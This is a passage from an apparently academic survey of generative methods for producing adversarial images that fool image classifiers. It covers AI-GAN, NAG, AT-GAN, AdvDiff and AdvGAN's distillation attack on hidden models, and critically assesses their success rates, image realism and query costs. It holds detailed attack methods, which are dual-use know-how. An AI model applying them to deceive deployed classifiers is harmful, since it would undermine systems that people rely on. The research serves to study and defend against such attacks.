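The success rates do not show that MAN is the stronger attack, because CAG had to fool three networks with one generator and the perturbation budgets differ. Han and colleagues scaled every test perturbation to an $L_2$ norm of $10\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of values in the image. This is equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 10 brightness levels, evidently on a scale from 0 to 255.

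Phan and colleagues report an $L_2$ norm of 0.1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but this is probably a root-mean-square change too. A true $L_2$ norm of 0.1, spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, would change each by less than a tenth of one brightness level, and rounding would erase most of it. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square change of 0.1 would be about 25 levels out of 255, or two and a half times MAN's budget.

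### Keeping the discriminator

MAN and CAG handle many targets without using a GAN. In *AI-GAN*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2020) kept the discriminator but redesigned it, rather than only giving AdvGAN's generator a target label. They expected the redesign to make the generator's attacks stronger and its training more stable.

GAN training tends to be unstable, and a target label could make it worse, because the generator has to learn ten or a hundred attacks at once while the discriminator learns to recognise all of them.

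#### A discriminator hardened by attacks

AI-GAN's discriminator has two outputs. The first estimates whether an image is clean or perturbed, as in AdvGAN. The second classifies the image, and its correct answer is always the true class $y$, even when the image is perturbed.

Bai and colleagues harden the second output by adding an attacker to the training loop. The attacker is ordinary PGD, run for seven steps to make an altered image $x_{\text{atk}}$ from a clean one. The discriminator then has to classify both this image and the generator's image, $x' = x + G(x,t)$, correctly. Writing $\mathcal{L}_S$ for its score at separating clean from perturbed images, the discriminator maximises

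$$\mathcal{L}_S + \mathbb{E}\log P_D(y \mid x_{\text{atk}}) + \mathbb{E}\log P_D(y \mid x'),$$

while the generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\log P_f(t \mid x') + \mathbb{E}\log P_D(t \mid x') - \mathcal{L}_S.$$

The generator has to produce examples that both the target model $f$ and the discriminator's classifier label as $t$, and that pass as clean. In the experiments, Bai and colleagues replaced the logarithmic fooling term with the Carlini–Wagner score gap that AdvGAN also uses. Training the discriminator with PGD makes it resist small perturbations, so the generator cannot fool it by exploiting the first weakness that training uncovers.

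*Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is a longer version of the work that adds results on more classes and larger images. It uses the same budgets as AdvGAN and applies the CIFAR-10 limit to CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset as well.

| Data and target model | Target classes | Average success | Weakest class | Strongest class |
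|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 10 | 99.14% | 97.04% | 99.96% |
| MNIST, model B | 10 | 98.50% | 96.26% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10 | 95.39% | 94.34% | 95.90% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 10 | 95.84% | 88.91% | 98.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 100 | 90.48% | | |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 100 | 87.76% | | |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 50 | 92.9% | | |

One AI-GAN generator did about as well as AdvGAN, which would need ten generators for ten classes. Bai and colleagues report that AI-GAN beat AdvGAN on three of the first four models and lost on ResNet-32. Their AdvGAN figures match those Xiao and colleagues published, except that the two CIFAR-10 figures are swapped. Using Xiao and colleagues' figures, AI-GAN wins on ResNet-32 and loses on Wide ResNet-34 by 3.5 points.

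#### Did the hardening help?

The matching figures suggest that Bai and colleagues did not retrain AdvGAN. They also do not report results for AdvGAN with a target label added, or for AI-GAN without its attacker. Their results show that a GAN with a target label can train successfully, but not whether it would have failed without the hardened discriminator.

Bai and colleagues base their claim about stability on earlier research on GANs in general, including Rob-GAN, which also brings adversarial examples into GAN training. *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) credits Rob-GAN with faster convergence. That makes the remedy plausible, but Rob-GAN is a different system with a different task.

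Another new part of AI-GAN, its pre-trained encoder, could also explain its success on 50 and 100 classes. Bai and colleagues pre-train the generator's encoder without labels, using a loss that rewards it for giving related images similar features, and expect this to make the main training easier. A fair test would start with AdvGAN plus a target label, add the classifying output, the attacker and the pre-trained encoder one at a time, and repeat each run several times to see how often training fails.

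The attacker also adds a lot of computation, because it runs seven PGD steps for every update of the discriminator. Bai and colleagues stopped at 50 ImageNet classes, explaining that adversarial training on all 1,000 can take 128 graphics cards. MAN and CAG had already covered all 1,000 without a discriminator, so someone who only wants to reach many targets has little reason to train one. A discriminator would be worth the extra computation only if it made the images look better, which AI-GAN's success rates do not measure.

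### Many outputs, one attack

A generator can make huge numbers of adversarial examples without making many different attacks. *Salient Feature Extractor* says that *MAG-GAN* (short for "massive attack generator via GAN"; Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) is meant to generate adversarial examples on a large scale, to explore networks' weaknesses and improve their defences. Both uses need varied examples, not only many of them, because thousands of copies of one attack expose only one weakness.

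Suppose a generator adds exactly the same perturbation to 10,000 photographs, and 98% of them fool the target model. The altered photographs look different because the originals were different, but the generator has produced only one attack. A defender who obtains one original and its altered version can subtract one from the other to recover the perturbation, then remove it from the remaining 9,999, apart from small errors where pixel values were clipped at black or white.

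Some perturbations, called universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), work on most images. Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, cite a UAP that changed the predicted label of 93.7% of ImageNet photographs on the network VGG-F. They also found that existing methods repeatedly produced nearly the same UAP, even when the starting point or the order of the training images changed.

Attack generators are prone to mode collapse because the target model evaluates each altered image separately. Using one good perturbation on 10,000 images gives as low a fooling loss as using 10,000 different good ones. A generator with a noise input can therefore reach that loss even if its output doesn't depend on the noise.

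A discriminator like AdvGAN's does not force the generator to produce varied attacks. When an ordinary GAN collapses to producing only the digit 3, its samples cover far less than the real data, and the discriminator can use that mismatch to tell them apart. An attack generator that adds the same faint pattern to every photograph still outputs cats, ships and lorries in the same proportions as the originals, so if the pattern is hard to detect, the discriminator has no such mismatch to use.

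*Salient Feature Extractor* describes AdvGAN's adversarial examples as diverse, but a trained AdvGAN generator produces only one perturbation for each photograph, so its perturbations vary only between photographs.

### NAG's reward for variety

Mopuri and colleagues wanted a generator that could produce the whole range of UAPs for a network. Their Network for Adversary Generation (NAG) takes only ten random numbers between −1 and 1 as input and turns them into a perturbation that can be added to any photograph. The last layer limits the change to 10 brightness levels per pixel.

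NAG uses a generator from GAN research but replaces the discriminator with the target model, whose weights are frozen. An ordinary discriminator would need real examples of universal perturbations to train on, and no collection of them existed.

The fooling loss lowers the probability $q'_c$ that the target model gives to its original prediction $c$ after the attack:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\log(1 - q'_c).$$

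The diversity loss compares two perturbations on the same image. Training adds a batch of $B$ perturbations to $B$ images, then shuffles the perturbations and adds them again, so that each image $x_n$ appears once with its own perturbation $\delta_n$ and once with another one, $\delta_{n'}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f^i(x_n + \delta_n),\; f^i(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big),$$

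where $f^i$ is the output of the target model's layer $i$ and $d$ is a distance. In the main experiments, $f^i$ is the final list of class probabilities and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_d$, with $\lambda = 1$.

#### How the weight changes the outcome

In this invented example, the target model has three classes and originally labels a photograph "cat". After an attack, it gives one class a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The table shows which class gets 0.8 under each of two perturbations, and the fooling loss for the first.

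| First / second perturbation | Fooling loss | Distance | Total, $\lambda = 1$ | Total, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / dog | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| dog / fox | 0.11 | 0.74 | −0.64 | −7.32 |
| cat / dog | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.87 | −5.81 |

The fooling loss alone does not distinguish the first two rows, but adding the diversity loss makes the second score much better. In the third row, the first perturbation fails to fool the model. The total loss for this failure is worse than for a repeated attack when $\lambda = 1$, but much better when $\lambda = 10$, because the diversity loss rewards any difference in the output, including the difference between an attack that works and one that doesn't.

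Mopuri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained three generators against ResNet-50. They measured variety by counting how many labels it took to cover 95% of the target model's predictions after the attack.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Raising the diversity loss weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels and lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 points. Raising it again to 10 added only 33 labels and lowered the fooling rate by more than 10 points. Some of the added labels may come from failed attacks. When an attack fails, the photograph keeps its old label, and these old labels are spread over all 1,000 classes, so a weaker attack tends to get a higher label count. The test also had no generator with $\lambda = 0$, which would have shown how badly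 the generator collapses without the diversity loss.

#### How varied were the attacks?

On VGG-F, 257 labels covered 95% of the predictions under NAG's perturbations, 48.6% more than the 173 under the earlier UAP method. Failed attacks do not explain the difference, since the fooling rates were almost equal at 94.1% and 93.7%. However, NAG's count is based on an average over ten perturbations. Averaging can raise the count even if each perturbation favours only a few labels, and Mopuri and colleagues do not say how many UAPs they used to get 173.

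The label count is also the wrong measure for detecting collapse. A single perturbation can produce many different labels when added to different photographs, so a generator that always returned the same UAP could still score around 173. And a targeted attack with a thousand very different perturbations would score 1 if it always reached its target.

NAG's other tests give better evidence of variety. Mopuri and colleagues picked two random noise vectors and generated perturbations at ten points on the line between them. With GoogLeNet as the target, the patterns changed gradually from circular to curtain-like to wavy, while the fooling rate stayed high. If the noise had no effect on the generator's output, all ten patterns would have been the same. In another example, four perturbations from one generator led to four different wrong labels for the same photograph.

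The perturbations also differed in how well they worked. Ten perturbations made for VGG-F fooled VGG-16, a different network, at an average rate of 52.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points.

These tests rule out complete collapse, but they do not measure how many distinct attacks NAG can make. Increasing the generator's random input from ten numbers to 50 or 100 left the fooling rate about the same and made the perturbations look less varied. Mopuri and colleagues judged variety by eye, and they chose the layer for the diversity loss the same way. Comparing class probabilities gave more visual variety than comparing features from either of two earlier layers, while the fooling rates of all three versions were within two percentage points of each other.

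One could measure the variety of attacks directly by keeping the photograph fixed, drawing many noise vectors and recording how far apart the resulting perturbations are. The measurement would include only perturbations that fool the target model, because differences among failed ones would inflate the result.

#### What a target label guarantees

A generator that takes the target label as an input can already produce different attacks on the same image. A classifier gives each input one label, so getting the same photograph classified as "dog" and as "fox" requires two different perturbations. Han and colleagues tested MAN with all ten CIFAR-10 labels on each of 5,000 images, and about 99% of attempts succeeded. One of the ten labels was the image's own class, so MAN made about nine working perturbations for a typical image.

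That guarantee does not mean that perturbations differ between photographs. MAN could have learned ten fixed perturbations, one for each class, and added the right one to every image. This would not be visible in the success rates of MAN, CAG and AI-GAN. A generator that takes the photograph as input can adapt its perturbation to it. CAG's heat-map term encourages this because the main object lies in a different place in each photograph, but nothing in the losses of MAN and AI-GAN directly rewards it.

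To test whether more targets made the examples more useful, Han and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples from different generators, then attacked it with an iterative form of FGSM with momentum. At the largest budget, accuracy was 63.4% after training on examples from one single-target GAP generator, 73.9% with five generators and 79.1% with all ten. A single MANc generator gave 81.1%. The extra targets evidently exposed weaknesses that one target had missed. One MANc generator did about as well as ten separate ones, so sharing the weights did not noticeably reduce the variety that mattered for this defence.

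### Describing the target with words or pictures

Generators conditioned on a target had become common by 2025. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes the earlier single-target generators as effective but says they require too much training when an attacker wants many classes. It divides the newer generators into those that receive class labels and those that receive text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a phrase.

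*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) explains the move to text. A one-hot vector carries no information about what a class means, so "husky" is as far from "malamute" as it is from "teapot". The generator CGSP used such vectors, and its successor CGNC got better results by encoding the class name with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

The criticism is only partly right for the classes used in training. MANr's first layer already turns each one-hot vector into a learned list of numbers, and CAG's class grids show that a generator can learn on its own that dogs resemble cats. The main weakness is with new classes, because a generator trained on 1,000 labels has no input for a 1,001st, while a text encoder can produce an embedding for any class name.

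A generator may still fail to attack a new class even if the class can be described to it. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that existing multi-target attacks overfit to their training classes. Its generator receives a picture of the target instead of a label or name, and learns to make the altered image resemble that picture in a network's features. The loss does not use class labels, which is meant to let the attack work on classes absent from training.

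*AIM* (2025) also guides its generator with a second image. For targeted attacks, one loss brings the altered image's target scores on a surrogate model closer to those of the guiding image, and another does the same for the model's middle-layer features. Neither loss needs a discriminator. Training a generator only on losses like these avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, which AI-GAN's hardened discriminator was meant to fix, but the training can still fail in other ways.

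Mode collapse is harder to dismiss. *Dual-Flow* and *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* both define the generator's task as producing a perturbation from an image and a target class, which requires only one working perturbation per pair. Han and colleagues suggested adding random noise to MAN as future work, but to improve transfer rather than variety.

A guiding picture could provide variety without any noise. An attacker who wants the label "spaniel" could supply a hundred photographs of spaniels and might get a hundred different perturbations for the same original. But the generator could also learn to ignore everything in the picture except the breed, just as a collapsed generator ignores its noise. The success rate on "spaniel" could be high in either case, so it can't show whether the perturbations vary.

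## Generating whole images from noise

An attack that generates a whole image from noise succeeds if people recognise what the image shows but the target model does not. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a stop sign. Earlier attackers put stickers or graffiti on a real sign, but someone could instead manufacture a new one, perhaps smaller or with a different font, that people still read as a stop sign and a classifier does not.

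They call such an image an unrestricted adversarial example. If $o(x)$ is the label people would give to image $x$, the definition requires only that $x$ looks legitimate to people and that $f(x) \neq o(x)$. Ordinary adversarial examples also meet this definition, but it doesn't require an original image or a perturbation budget. A defence that only withstands small changes therefore gives no guarantee against these attacks.

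### Searching the noise of an ordinary GAN

Song and colleagues first train an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes noise $z$ and a class $y$, such as "3". Alongside the usual discriminator, they train a second network $c$ to classify both real and generated images, and the generator's loss falls when $c$ assigns the generated image to the requested class. They don't use the target model in this training, so the GAN learns to generate realistic images of each class but not to attack the target.

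The attack comes afterwards, as a search for noise that makes the finished generator draw a picture the target model misreads. To get a picture of class $y$ that the model labels $t$, Song and colleagues minimise

$$-\log P_f(t \mid g(z,y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log P_c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

The first term raises the target model's probability for class $t$. The second keeps the $m$ noise values close to a random starting point $z^0$, so that different starting points lead to different pictures. Without it, the search might always end at the same picture, much like mode collapse. The third term favors images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to class $y$, on the assumption that this classifier makes different mistakes from the target model.

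Each search takes between 100 and 500 gradient steps, and if it fails, the attacker draws a new starting point and tries again. This is a white-box, per-input attack, even though it uses a GAN, and it does not involve the discriminator. In a variant, the search also adds noise to the generated image, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

Song and colleagues argue that a small step in the noise can change the classifier's answer without changing the image's true class because the classifier is more sensitive than the generator. The generator turns a short list of numbers into a large image, which the classifier reduces to a few scores. Under strong assumptions about random linear functions, this difference in size makes the classifier more sensitive. The researchers believe something similar holds for real networks but have not proved it.

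### No original, no certain label

An image generated from noise may not show the class the attacker intended. If the generator was meant to draw a 3 but drew something like an 8, the classifier's answer of "8" is not an error. The search favors this outcome when the target class is "8", because an ordinary 8 minimizes the first term of the loss. Only the other two terms and the generator's training discourage it. In their MNIST experiments, Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero, so nothing in the search checked the class of the digits.

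Five online workers looked at each image and chose a class, or "N/A" if the image looked illegitimate or fitted none of the classes. The majority vote became the true label. On real MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the known label 99.6% of the time, so careless workers can explain only a few of the rejections.

The first test used two certified defences, which are classifiers trained so that a mathematical proof limits the effect of small perturbations. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs cap an attacker's success at 35.0% and 5.8%. Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit against each defence, all of which the target model misclassified by design. Raters accepted 86.6% and 88.8% of them as the requested digit. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the defences, because the proofs do not cover images generated from noise.

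Rejection rates varied widely between digits. Against the first defence, raters accepted 96.8% of the eights but only 48.3% of the ones. Against the second, they accepted 96.3% of the eights and 57.3% of the ones. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small change may be enough to turn it into something else.

For targeted attacks, Song and colleagues chose models trained on adversarial examples, and again counted only images whose label the raters confirmed. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the target model classified as female or male.

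| Data | Accuracy on real images | PGD's success | Noise search | Noise search with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures are for small, untargeted perturbations, so they show how well the models resist ordinary attacks but are not a fair comparison with the generated images. The CelebA figure also needs caution because, with two classes, a rater who guesses will agree with the requested class about half the time.

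A majority vote also hides disagreement among raters. All five agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. Images that keep their label can also still look synthetic. When Song and colleagues paired their MNIST images with real digits, raters picked out the synthetic one 76.8% of the time in the first certified-defence experiment and 78.2% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters spotted PGD's images more often, at 92.9% and 87.6%, when its budget was large enough to fool the defences about as often as Song and colleagues' images did.

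#### What rejected images do to a success rate

Suppose an attacker asks a generator for 100 threes, and the target model labels 90 of them as something else. Raters then look at those 90 and reject 20, some because they look like eights and some because they look like nothing in particular. That leaves 70 valid successes, which can appear in a paper as any of these rates:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
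|---|---|---|
| Images the model labels differently from the request | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Valid successes among all images | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Valid successes among images the model labels differently | 70 of 90 | 77.8% |
| Model errors on valid images, if raters accept the other ten | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |

Song and colleagues report how often the pictures keep their label, the same kind of rate as the 77.8% figure. Their rates don't measure how often a search succeeds, because their procedure discards failed searches before the raters see any pictures. A study without raters can report only how often a search succeeds, like the 90% figure.

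### Training the generator to attack

A search of several hundred steps for each picture is slow. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, moved the search into training, as AdvGAN had done for perturbations. Their method has two stages. The first trains an ordinary class-conditional GAN, with a discriminator, to draw realistic images. The second drops the discriminator, makes a copy of the generator and trains the copy to attack, while the original generator $G_0$ stays fixed. With $H$ as the usual classification loss, the copy $G$ minimises

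$$\alpha\, H\big(f(G(z,y)),\, t\big) + \beta\, \big\|G_0(z,y) + \rho - G(z,y)\big\|_2,$$

where $\rho$ is a small amount of random noise. The second term supplies a stand-in for the missing original, namely the picture that $G_0$ draws from the same noise and class. Once trained, the copy needs neither gradients nor the target model, and it makes 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on four small networks, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has images of ten types of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The table gives the range across the four networks. "Hardened" networks had trained on adversarial examples from an iterative attack such as PGD.

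| Data | Training of the target model | PGD | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 91.7% to 100% | 98.7% to 99.9% |
| MNIST | Hardened | 5.9% to 81.1% | 90.0% to 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 85.4% to 100% | 96.1% to 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hardened | 28.8% to 34.7% | 91.6% to 93.5% |

AT-GAN's rates are higher than Song and colleagues' 85.2%, but they should be compared with the 90% figure because they count every image whose predicted label differs from the requested one, with no human check on what the image shows. If raters rejected AT-GAN's digits as often as they rejected Song and colleagues', its 98.7% would fall to between 85% and 88%. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the two attacks generate different images.

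Wang and colleagues also reran the noise search on their own MNIST networks and got success rates of only 18.1% to 57.3%. Different target models may explain part of the gap, and so may different ways of counting successes. Song and colleagues restart a failed search, whereas a rerun with one attempt per image would count it as a failure.

#### Does the stand-in protect the label?

It could, if the attacking generator's pictures stayed very close to $G_0$'s. Wang and colleagues give a proof that the two generators' distributions become the same as the largest distance between their corresponding pictures shrinks to zero. But at zero distance the attacking generator produces the same pictures as $G_0$, so there is no attack. The proof also wrongly assumes that images close to each other must have similar probability densities.

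The distance term is a weighted penalty, so it discourages large changes without ruling them out. Wang and colleagues' targeted examples do not keep the shape of the digits that $G_0$ generated from the same noise. This freedom makes the method attractive, but it also makes the correct label uncertain again.

The AT-GAN paper supports its claim of realism with sample pictures and t-SNE, a technique that arranges images on a plane so that similar ones are near each other. On both datasets, AT-GAN's images formed the pattern closest to that of real test images. This is reasonable evidence that the images resemble the data as a group, but it cannot replace asking someone whether a particular picture is a 3.

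Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier attack, saying that it needs human evaluation because an image that a classifier accepts is not necessarily realistic. When other attacks transferred better than theirs on Fashion-MNIST, they explained that less realistic images lead to a higher attack rate. Unrealistic images could also have raised their own attack rates.

#### Where the discriminator stays

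In *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Yu, Song and Lu (2019) present CGAN-F, which adds a fooling loss to the objective of a conditional GAN. The generator is thus trained to produce images that both pass the discriminator and work as attacks. Combining these goals tends to degrade the images, so they begin with ordinary GAN training and return to it for one iteration at regular intervals to keep the images recognisable to people.

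CGAN-F worked well on pairs with a similar outline, such as pullover and coat, and poorly on pairs like trouser and sneaker. But the true label is least certain for similar pairs, so an image of a garment halfway between a pullover and a coat might fool the classifier or might actually show a coat. Yu and colleagues judge CGAN-F from sample images and give no success rate, so their experiment shows little more than that the approach is possible. Their second design, CGAN-Adv, generates an image and a separate perturbation from the same noise and combines them. It better preserved details such as the patterns on shirts.

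### From GANs to diffusion models

All these GAN attacks used small pictures of digits, clothes or faces. For ImageNet-type photographs, diffusion models have largely replaced GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, and a label can specify what the picture should show.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, explain why GANs struggle here. A GAN's noise vector is short, so a small push can change the whole picture, and the generator never trained on noise that an attack has pushed. The result is often a distorted picture or an honest picture of the target class, which they call a flipped label. A diffusion model allows many tiny pushes instead, each applied to the picture as it takes shape. After each cleaning step $k$, AdvDiff adds

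$$\sigma_k^2\, s\, \nabla \log P_f(t \mid x_{k-1}),$$

where $x_{k-1}$ is the partly cleaned picture, $\sigma_k$ is the noise level at that step and $s$ sets the strength. Once the picture is complete, the attack uses the target model's verdict to adjust the starting noise and runs the process again, five times for ImageNet. It uses a ready-made diffusion model and trains nothing. Like the noise search, it needs gradients from the target model for every picture.

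Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with two other diffusion attacks, AdvDiffuser and DiffAttack, and with Song and colleagues' noise search run on two stronger GANs. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of images differs from real ones in a network's features, so lower is better.

| Attack | Image model | Fooled ResNet-50 | Seconds per image | FID without attack | FID with attack |
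|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise search | SAGAN | 99.3% | 10.4 | 41.9 | 52.8 |
| Noise search | BigGAN | 96.8% | 11.2 | 19.3 | 25.4 |
| AdvDiffuser | Diffusion | 95.4% | 38.6 | 12.3 | 26.8 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 92.8% | 28.2 | 12.3 | 20.5 |
| AdvDiff | Diffusion | 99.8% | 9.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |

AdvDiff made the most realistic images by this measure, but mainly because it started from a better image model. The attack worsened FID by about 31% for both BigGAN and AdvDiff. Other measures favour AdvDiff more clearly. Precision, roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, dropped from 0.95 to 0.81 for BigGAN but only from 0.94 to 0.90 for AdvDiff. The inception score fell by 48% for BigGAN and 10% for AdvDiff, though Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an attack distorts this score if it also fools the classifier used to calculate it.

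#### What the change did not fix

The success rates in the table are again of the 90% kind, and Dai and colleagues say that some "successes" of GAN attacks should count as failures. They infer flipped labels from changes in precision and a related measure, so they have no count of the images whose label a person would reject. They report that AdvDiff rarely flips a label, but they also describe its pictures as combining features of the requested class with features of the target. A mushroom with some features of another object may be a fair test of a classifier, or people may disagree about what it shows.

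Speed has not improved much either. AdvDiff is slightly faster than the noise search and three to four times as fast as the other diffusion attacks, but it takes 9.2 seconds per image, so it loses the speed that attack generators were built to provide. AT-GAN makes thousands of images per second, though they are much smaller and simpler.

Later work also uses diffusion models. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes GAN-based images as poor in quality. It adjusts the diffusion model's score, which directs each cleaning step, whereas AdvDiffuser inserts PGD into the process. *VENOM* (2025) uses text to guide generation.

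#### Can people tell?

The best human evidence on diffusion attacks concerns edited photographs. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three colour-changing attacks and three diffusion-based ones with 346 participants. Each person rated 50 real and 50 attacked images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). An attack passed only if a statistical test showed that the average ratings of real and attacked images were within 0.2 points of each other. This is stricter than failing to find a difference, which a small or careless study can easily do.

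All six attacks failed. They included the attack from Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), who had claimed in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* that people find its changes difficult to detect. DiffAttack also failed, although its FID was better than the BigGAN attack's in Dai and colleagues' comparison, so a decent automatic score does not guarantee that people will be fooled. Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o in place of human raters, and it consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks. They recommend it only as a first screen.

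They use "unrestricted" for edits that no pixel norm limits. Their definition excludes images generated from scratch because it compares each attacked image with an original. Their rating test would still work for generated images, since it compares group averages and doesn't require participants to see matching pairs. They say earlier studies that used raters, including those by Song and colleagues and Dai and colleagues, did not provide statistically significant evidence of realism.

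Realism and label validity need separate questions, though. SCOOTER's participants judged whether an image looked modified, not what it showed, so a flawless picture of an 8 would earn a high rating even if the attacker had asked for a 3. Fazlija and colleagues did reduce another source of doubt by choosing ImageNet photographs with exactly one recognised object, because a model shown two can correctly identify the second and still appear to have been fooled.

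## Attacking models whose internals are hidden

An attack generator learns from gradients, which a hidden target model doesn't provide. The attacker therefore trains the generator against a surrogate model. They can query the target and train a copy on its outputs, or they can use a public model and rely on the attacks also working on the target. Querying makes the surrogate more like the target, but it costs money and the target's owner may notice.

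### Copying the target

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of making a copy for AdvGAN. In static distillation, the attacker collects images, asks the target model $b$ to classify them, and trains a surrogate $f$ to give the same answers by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(f(x), b(x)\big),$$

where $H$ is the usual classification loss. The generator then trains as in the semi-white-box attack, with $f$ in place of the target. The attacker doesn't need the target's own training images. In these experiments, though, the images came from the same dataset, so the attacker knew what the target was for and had plenty of suitable pictures.

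Dynamic distillation keeps querying while the generator trains. Each round has two steps:

1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current surrogate, whose weights stay fixed.
2. Send the generator's latest images to the target, then retrain the surrogate on the target's answers to both these and the original images.

The table compares the success rates with those of the semi-white-box attack under the same perturbation budgets (0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10).

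| Target model | Static | Dynamic | Semi-white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (MNIST) | 30.7% | 93.4% | 97.9% |
| B (MNIST) | 66.6% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| C (MNIST) | 87.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 10.3% | 78.5% | 94.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34 (CIFAR-10) | 13.3% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

Static distillation trains the surrogate only on ordinary images, so the surrogate and target may still disagree on altered ones. Suppose the attacker wants 3s classified as 8s, and the two models agree on every clean digit. The generator may find a faint pattern that makes the surrogate classify a 3 as an 8 while the target still classifies it as a 3. With static distillation, the generator keeps using this pattern because the surrogate is never trained on the target's outputs for altered digits. With dynamic distillation, the attacker sends the altered digits to the target and trains the surrogate on the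 resulting label, "3". The pattern then stops fooling the surrogate, which raises the fooling loss and pushes the generator towards patterns that fool both models.

The surrogate had the same architecture as model C, which probably explains why static distillation reached 87.3% against C but only 30.7% against A. With dynamic distillation, the three MNIST results were within four points of each other. On CIFAR-10, both rates were more than 16 points below those of the semi-white-box attack.

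Dynamic distillation also uses more queries than static distillation. Xiao and colleagues don't report results for a static surrogate trained with the same number of extra queries on ordinary images, so part of the gain could come from the extra queries alone. That part is unlikely to be large on MNIST, because a surrogate can match a 99%-accurate digit classifier on clean images without much data.

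They say that AdvGAN can attack hidden models without depending on transferability. *Towards Multiple Black-boxes Attack via Adversarial Example Generation Network* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2021) classes it as a transfer attack, which seems more accurate. The queries correct the surrogate, but the generator's gradients always come from the surrogate, not the target.

#### What the queries cost

Xiao and colleagues give no query count, but a hypothetical example shows how the number grows. For an attacker with 10,000 images, static distillation takes 10,000 queries. Dynamic distillation takes another 10,000 after each pass through the images, because the generator's outputs have changed. After 20 passes, the total is 210,000. AdvGAN also requires a separate generator for each target class, so covering ten classes could take about two million queries, though reusing a surrogate corrected for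 one class might reduce the number needed for the next.

Once the generator is trained, it needs no more queries. An attack that used 1,000 queries per image would exceed the generator's 210,000 training queries after 210 images. But the attacker has to send all the training queries before the first attack, which gives the owner time to notice. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that querying is extremely costly and inevitably alerts the owner. "Inevitably" is too strong for a busy public service, but a few hundred thousand faintly distorted pictures from one account would be easy to spot.

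Duan and colleagues tested AdvGAN with dynamic distillation on networks that classify faces as female or male. The attack succeeded on 80.1% to 87.9% of images, depending on the target and dataset, with the root-mean-square change to each image limited to 12, apparently in brightness levels out of 255. They gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target, an advantage that a real attacker may not have.

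Training time also adds up when there are several hidden models. For six classifiers of facial attributes, such as age or glasses, AdvGAN needed six generators and 201.3 hours of training. Its success fell to 67.3% and 63.8% on the two deepest networks. Duan and colleagues' own system, MBbA, shares parts of the generator between targets and took 45.7 hours. It uses no surrogate and puts the target's outputs into the generator's loss. Training on that loss requires gradients through the target, and Duan and colleagues don't explain how to get them from queries, so MBbA's results may belong with the semi-white-box attacks.

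### Training on relative scores

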